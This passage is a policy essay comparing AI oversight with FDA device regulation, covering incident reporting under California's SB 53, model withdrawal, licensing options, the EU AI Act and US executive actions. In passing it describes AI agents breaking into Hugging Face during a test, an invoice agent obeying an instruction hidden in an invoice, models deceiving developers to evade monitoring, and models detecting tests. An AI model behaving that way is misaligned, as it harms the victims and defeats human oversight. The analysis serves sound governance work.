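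- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

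The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the rule on deception could apply. At an August hearing, an official from the emergency office said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena think that is less clear. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, but it would be hard to show that the incident materially raised the risk of catastrophe. They object that a developer must already know a great deal about an incident to tell whether the law applies, although the purpose of a report is to gather that information.

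The device rules avoid this problem by requiring makers to report malfunctions that could cause serious harm if they happened again. Only 14% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied concerned an injury or death. If makers had reported only those, the FDA would have received far fewer warnings about torn sleeves and failing cameras. SB 53 leaves out most similar incidents, where an agent does something alarming but nobody gets hurt.

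One argument for a narrow reporting duty is that an emergency office with few AI specialists could be overwhelmed by reports. FDA's database also shows how little a large number of poor reports can prove. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But a broader duty need not produce a large number of reports or make them all urgent. Arnold and Llerena suggest choosing incidents by how much they would teach the government about the risks, and letting companies report the less pressing ones periodically, in some cases anonymously. They also want reports to include more detail, since current state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

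The public does not know how many reports California has received. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

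Pressure for a broader duty has come from several sources. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which opposed SB 53 before it passed, has now asked the state to strengthen it, and that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the law as a first step but argues that California should ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

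The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems separately from the models inside them. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. This requirement will have little effect until the postponed rules on high-risk AI begin to apply. Even then, the maker of a surgical robot would have to report only violations of fundamental rights under the Act, because medical device rules already cover injuries.

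Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most powerful ones, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's voluntary code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. That category fits the Hugging Face break-in better than anything in SB 53, though it is less clear how the duty to report applies to a model the developer is still testing and has not released. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so they would not give the public a count of incidents.

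Probably none of these rules would cover the invoice agent. Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a $4,800 payment to a fraudster is far below the $1 billion threshold. Even if the agent made the same mistake for 10,000 customers, costing them $48 million in total, SB 53 would not require a report.

### Withdrawing a model

A developer can withdraw a model hosted on computers it controls much faster than a device maker can recall a robot. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

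| | Surgical robot | Hosted model | Model with released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the maker stops its use | Writes to hospitals, sends repairs or collects the machine | Switches users to another version or cuts them off | Withdraws the download and asks others to stop using it |
| Time needed | Days to months | Minutes to days | No end point, because copies remain |
| What withdrawal cannot undo | Injuries | Payments, deletions and messages already sent | The same, plus later use of the copies |

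A fast rollback helps less if nobody has noticed the harm. In the example of the faulty payment update, 600 payments had gone astray after 30 days. If withdrawal then took another week, the total would reach 740. An instant rollback would prevent 140 of those losses, but finding the fault within a day would prevent nearly all of the 740.

A rollback also needs a safe version to return to. If the update fixed a security flaw, going back to the old version restores the flaw. Customers may also have rebuilt their own software around the new version. If a company has given all its payments to an agent and moved the accounts staff to other work, cutting off the agent could leave suppliers unpaid. Anyone who approves an agent for such work should ask who would take over and how often they practise.

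The developer normally decides whether to withdraw a model, and loses money if it does. Nine of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared in December 2025 set out conditions for halting a planned deployment, but each company judges for itself whether it has met them. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to keep a way to shut their models down, but SB 53 does not. In 2025, a California Assembly committee proposed a milder rule that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

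*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let senior federal officials order the recall of a model that had caused severe harm or risked doing so. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This seems sensible, because a hosted model can be withdrawn quickly and the time limit would reduce the damage from a mistaken order. This emergency power would be of little use against faults that take a month to appear, which need an ordinary recall power with a lower standard of urgency.

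None of this works once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can publish a safer version and ask websites to remove the old one, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's computers. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because countless open models are already available.

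That is true of the weights but not of every product built on them. If the invoice company used an open model, a regulator could still order it to stop making payments, and its bank could block the account. An open model also makes change control easier, because the company can keep the exact version it tested for as long as it likes. The danger comes from users whom no regulator supervises, because the developer cannot take the model back from them after release.

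A developer can at least delay that decision. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse before releasing each larger one. It found no strong evidence of misuse and released the full model in November. GPT-2 could do very little by current standards and OpenAI acted voluntarily, so this shows only that the approach is possible. For a powerful agent, the developer could first offer a hosted version, which it can withdraw, and release the weights only after a long period of use in which outsiders could report harm.

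## Who would license AI agents, and for what

OpenAI chose to withhold the full GPT-2 for nine months. To require such caution, a government would have to decide who needs a licence and what the licence covers. This is fairly simple for a surgical robot, because the FDA authorises a particular device for a stated use. But a government regulating AI agents could license the model, the company that developed it, the finished agent, or one use of the agent.

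### One payment and four possible licences

Suppose a small company rents a model from a large developer, adds tools, instructions and payment limits, and sells the result as the invoice agent. A customer connects its bank account to the agent. A criminal then hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent sends $4,800 to the criminal's account.

| Object of the licence | Who applies | What a regulator could catch | What a regulator would miss |
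|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Large developer | A model that readily obeys instructions hidden in documents | Weak payment limits, which the small company sets later |
| Developer | Large developer | Careless testing, poor security, ignored reports of faults | The small company, which trains no models |
| Deployed agent | Small company | An agent that can pay accounts outside the customer's list | Tools the customer adds, and a clerk who approves everything |
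| Use (paying suppliers) | Small company or its customer | Any payment system, with or without AI, that accepts new bank details unchecked | The same agent doing something else, such as breaking into computers |

Licensing the deployed agent is closest to how FDA regulates surgical robots, and to the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. It would probably do the most to prevent this fraud, since the regulator could require limits in the payment software. The difficulty is the number of applications. If 10,000 companies sold agents and each made one significant change a month, a regulator would receive 120,000 applications a year. FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through 510(k).

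A licence to release a model, sell an agent or use one would have come too late for the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. Only a licence for the developer, or for developing the model, could have covered it.

### What approval regulation needs

People who want an "FDA for AI" usually have drug regulation in mind. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether that model of regulation would suit the most advanced AI models. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a company must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator decides from the results whether to allow that step.

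The definition excludes a lot of existing regulation, such as rules that require tests or reports but don't let the government block a release, and rules that restrict who enters a market but don't require experiments. Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and the veto strengthen each other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. A company that expects to need further approvals also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. This incentive might work well on AI developers, who release new models much more often than drug companies release new drugs.

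Carpenter and Ezell then identify the conditions that make approval regulation workable in medicine, and compare them with AI.

| Condition | Medicine | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule or a Class III device | Developers and users keep changing the model and the software around it |
| Identifiable companies | Patents and high costs make them easy to find | A few large developers, but many companies that modify or deploy models |
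| Tests that measure the risk | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, with established statistics | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Companies register trials, and outside experts help design them | Developers test privately and document it unevenly |
| Visible development | Insurers and prescribers notice unapproved products | Large training runs need big data centres, but small modifications do not |
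| Supporting institutions | Doctors, hospitals, insurers and courts | Still at an early stage |

Surgical robots are Class II devices, so they do not fully fit the medical column either. As a precedent for strict approval of AI, they represent a milder regime than the one Carpenter and Ezell analyse.

### Where AI fits badly

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a new product, because new tools can alter a model's risks just as retraining can. The regulator would be overwhelmed if it had to approve every change, but approval would soon mean little if companies could change anything without it. Regulators can pool evidence from thousands of patients with the same hip implant because the implants are alike. If 1,000 companies have each altered the same model, it is unclear how much regulators could learn about the others from a failure at one.

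Uncertainty about harm is a deeper problem. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds. In the first, which they take from the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. For example, we know that an agent might delete a company's records, but we don't have a good estimate of how often it will. In the second, people cannot list all the possible events.

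Red-teaming helps only partly. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to bank stress tests. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers are also likely to focus on failures they can already imagine.

AI risks can also spread in ways that most drug risks cannot. A failed drug is usually kept off the market and harms nobody, but an unreleased model can still be stolen, and a rival can build something similar. This raises the question of whether developers should need approval before a large training run, much earlier than FDA would normally become involved with a robot. A flaw in a widely used model may also affect many countries at once, so differences between national rules matter more than they do for medicines. Developers could also move to wherever the rules were weakest.

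Even in medicine, the regulator does not always get the evidence it wants. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study the drugs further. An AI regulator that allowed early release in exchange for later studies should expect the same problem.

### How approval could still become workable

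Carpenter and Ezell explicitly reject the conclusion that approval of AI is impossible. When American drug regulation began in 1906, the government could not block a medicine before sale, but it could inspect medicines and remove them from the market. The law added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. These changes depended partly on crises, but also on progress in statistics and clinical trials.

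AI regulation could develop similarly. Registration and incident reports might show which harms are common, researchers might then build reliable tests for them, and a legislature could make passing those tests a condition of release. How easily regulators can monitor developers also depends on the industry. If training a leading model stays very expensive, regulators will have few companies to watch, and data centre owners may notice large training runs that a developer has not reported.

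The obvious objection is that this took medicine most of a century. Carpenter and Ezell concede that an incremental approach has a serious flaw if the worst harms come early, because society might not recover well enough to learn from them. Their work received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing AI risk, so one would not predict their scepticism about approval from the funder's interests.

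Two years later, the evidence on these conditions is mixed. Six companies signed the White House's accord in September 2026, which suggests that the main developers are not hard to find. Testing has improved, but unlike drugs, AI models now often detect when they are being tested. Reliable measurement of risk still seems the condition furthest from being met.

### Licensing the company instead

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) try to avoid the problem of defining the product. They argue that rules for advanced AI should apply to companies based on characteristics such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball later joined the White House's science office, but the paper does not represent government policy.

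They mainly criticize rules that apply to a model once its training has used more than a set number of calculations. A California bill vetoed in 2024 set the threshold at 10²⁶. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by spending longer on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. A regulator could instead base the threshold on dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

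Ball and Ramakrishnan also list risks that come from the company more than from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check, and rules on models would miss all three.

They have different objections to regulating uses. If a model has learned to deceive people, its users are poorly placed to detect this and may be the victims. Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. Under a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement.

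Ball and Ramakrishnan explain their preference for regulating companies by comparing AI with banking. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a bank's failure can make a safe account risky overnight. A hosted AI agent is more like the bank account, because its developer can change it at any time. They propose that developers report new abilities and dangerous tendencies regularly and before major decisions, so that nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

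This answers the definition problem well, but it leaves many companies uncovered. The seller of the invoice agent would spend far less than $1 billion a year, so the rules would not apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may also spread to smaller developers, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those developers. Their paper also does not endorse licensing. It leaves open what the covered companies must do, which could range from publishing information to accepting inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants.

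### The case for approval before release

The strongest reason to act before release is that acting afterwards puts most of the work on the people with the fewest resources. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* argues that when a government relies on later enforcement, somebody has to discover the harm, publicize it and persuade an agency to investigate, often too late to repair the damage. Under premarket review, the manufacturer has to prove its case first. Robodoc's history supports this, since patients limped for years before a controlled trial found the difference in dislocations.

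The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, argues in *Lessons from the FDA Model* that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected efficacy, and that regulators need to consider the two together. An invoice agent that never pays a criminal but rejects half of all genuine invoices is safe but nearly worthless. Efficacy is easy to measure for the invoice agent but very hard to measure for a general model, because someone must first decide what the model is for.

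Some developers have themselves asked for licensing. In 2023 testimony to the US Senate, quoted by the AI Now Institute, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could withdraw the licence, models would have to pass specific tests, and independent experts would check the results. Anderljung and colleagues similarly proposed that year a licence to deploy an advanced model widely, and perhaps another to develop it.

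In 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a regime modelled on aviation. Aviation is a useful comparison because it requires several separate approvals. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design, certifies the airline that flies it and licenses the pilot, while a separate board investigates accidents. For AI, this would mean separate permissions for the model, the company that deploys it and perhaps the person in charge. However, engineers know what makes a wing break and can load one until it does, while nobody has an equally good test of whether an agent will be honest.

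Altman and Amodei also have commercial interests in the outcome. A large company can afford a compliance department, and a licence might keep smaller rivals out. But a regulator could also delay their most profitable products, so their support is not simply self-serving. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute with no models to sell, also draws on the FDA. It favours oversight from before a product is designed until after it is on the market, with approval as only one stage.

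### The case against

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes as critics, call licensing a "recipe for technological stagnation". Delaying a useful agent by a year also harms the people it would have helped in that year. Regulators may neglect this harm because the public sees the damage an approved product does but rarely notices the benefits lost when a product is held back.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an agency with a veto over AI would be open to capture, in which the companies it regulates gain too much influence over it. Politicians could also use the agency to punish companies they disliked. Cato considers this danger especially serious for AI because people use models to produce speech. Unlike a government that can block a surgical robot, one that can block a chatbot might influence what people read and write.

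Cato's main example is what happened to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026. When the company decided to widen access, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic saw no practical way to enforce this, so it shut the models down. Fable came back some weeks later with new restrictions, after private talks. According to Cato, the government justified its action with verbal evidence, and nobody published a standard for what made the model too dangerous or what made it safe again. Cato calls the result a disguised licensing system that is in some ways worse than an open one.

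This is a serious criticism of secret and improvised control, but a weaker one of licensing by statute. Cato points out that even the FDA's process, which it considers deeply flawed, has technical grounds, predictable procedures and oversight by Congress. It wants Congress to create a limited statutory regime, with published reasons and a chance to appeal. A supporter of licensing could accept most of that. They would still disagree over which risks justify a veto and whether an agency would stay within its limits.

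AI Now shares some of Cato's worries, though from the opposite political direction. It warns that an FDA for AI could lead to "check-box certification" and regulatory capture, and distract from laws that agencies can already enforce. Supporters of such an agency might reply that self-regulation does not prevent capture, since companies then write the rules directly. No country has run an agency like this long enough for evidence from AI to settle the question.

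### American law in December 2026

There is no federal licence for an AI model or agent. The nearest thing to a review before release comes from an executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has three main parts:

- Agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
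- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- Nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for a new model.

The last provision stops officials from treating the order as a source of licensing power, but it does not prevent Congress from creating a licence. The order also does not grade systems by autonomy. A model that is good at hacking could be covered even if it never acts without permission, and the invoice agent would not be covered just because it pays suppliers by itself.

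According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft called for 90 days of access. Some lawyers still think the order is important. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but points to the "significant institutional architecture" it creates, which a later government could presumably make compulsory. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the president to publish the confidential framework for these reviews. FDA also keeps trade secrets confidential, but a company can read its guidance before deciding what to test.

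The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is broader. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. The accord creates no legal requirements, although it accepts that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) less generously summed up the terms as telling companies to "police yourselves".

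*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December requirement for an auditor by signing a contract, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything.

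The choice of auditor is also undecided. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a giant loophole. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. European device law has an answer. A manufacturer pays the notified body that assesses its device, but a government decides which organisations may act as notified bodies and can withdraw that status.

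Federal proposals differ on how to oversee AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a compulsory programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. A Senate bill, S. 3952, contains a title on voluntary standards and evaluation tools (U.S. Congress). The White House's legislative framework would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

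*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, refers to autonomy when it defines artificial intelligence to include systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". But this is one of several alternative definitions, and a system either meets it or does not. A licensing system based on degrees of autonomy would need intermediate levels.

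### European duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for general-purpose models, but they are not a licence either. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The developer must also tell companies that build products on the model about its abilities and limits. This information would help the invoice agent's seller, which cannot inspect the model it rents.

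Besides reporting serious incidents, developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of such thresholds applies less strongly here, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

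A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold and carry out the required work itself, but it does not need the Commission's approval before release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These rules are not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because the tests do not lead to a government decision before the model goes on sale.

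The Commission has also partly defined what counts as a new model. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The invoice company, which adds tools and instructions, would be far below that. This threshold keeps small companies out of the rules, but it also leaves out changes that could greatly increase what an agent can do.

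### What a licensing body would have to work with

The FDA can run an approval system because it has legal powers, evidence, staff and money. The bodies that now deal with advanced AI have some of these.

| | FDA, for medical devices | US federal review of AI models | European Commission's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release | Yes, by statute | None under the June order | Not in advance, but can restrict or withdraw a model later |
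| Evidence | Makers must submit it | Developers decide whether to give access | Can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit makers | No inspectors; under the accord, companies hire auditors | Can appoint experts to evaluate a model |
| Money | Fees from makers, and public funds | Existing public budgets | EU budget |

The largest gap in the United States is the lack of statutory power. FDA had legal authority behind its 2013 warning letter to Intuitive. NSA staff may be better at judging a model's hacking abilities than anyone at FDA, but the June order gives them no power to make a developer take part.

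Congress could quickly create the power to license AI agents, but hiring the staff to use it would take longer. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The FDA's main AI testing unit had about 40 AI scientists before the 2025 cuts. Experienced AI researchers are expensive, and many of the people best able to judge new models work for the companies that make them or expect to later.

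Fees could pay for some of this. In fiscal year 2025, FDA charged a standard fee of $540,783 for a premarket approval application and $24,335 for a 510(k), with lower rates for small businesses. Even the higher fee would be trivial for any company that signed the accord, but it could keep a small agent company out of the market. Fees also make an agency partly dependent on the industry it regulates, which again raises the risk of capture. A legislature can reduce that risk by setting the fees in law, so that a company cannot withhold payment after an unwelcome decision, as a developer could with an auditor it hires directly.

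### Licensing agents use by use

Existing regulators could avoid much of the delay, because they already have legal powers and know their own fields. If an agent makes treatment decisions, the FDA could review it as a medical device. The Federal Aviation Administration could examine an agent that helps fly an aircraft. Utah's prescription pilot programme shows that a state licensing body can set terms for a single task, although the state was suspending a rule rather than issuing a licence.

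In the case of the invoice agent, banking regulators could require banks to compare the name on a payment with the name on the account before sending it, as most British banks already do. The check would stop many payments to criminals, whether an agent or a clerk had entered the details. The regulator would not need to grade the agent's autonomy or know which model it used.

However, the coverage would be patchy. An agent that reads a contract, writes a program and pays a bill might come under legal practice rules for the contract and banking rules for the payment. It would usually need no permission to write the program, because anyone may write software, even though programming is the skill most closely related to breaking into other people's computers.

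A sector regulator would also struggle to examine the model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies deploying AI often lack the developer's information about it, so a banking regulator that asked the invoice company how the model was trained would probably get no useful answer. If twelve regulators each tried to test the same model, they would repeat one another's work and compete for the same few specialists.

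It would be better for one specialist body to examine the largest developers and their models and share its findings with the regulators of particular uses. If it found that a new model was easily misled by instructions hidden in documents, the banking regulator could require a person to confirm new bank details until the developer fixed the fault. The United States would need a new law to let the specialist body demand the evidence. The body would also need permission to share its results, which is doubtful if the tests are classified, as they are under the June order.
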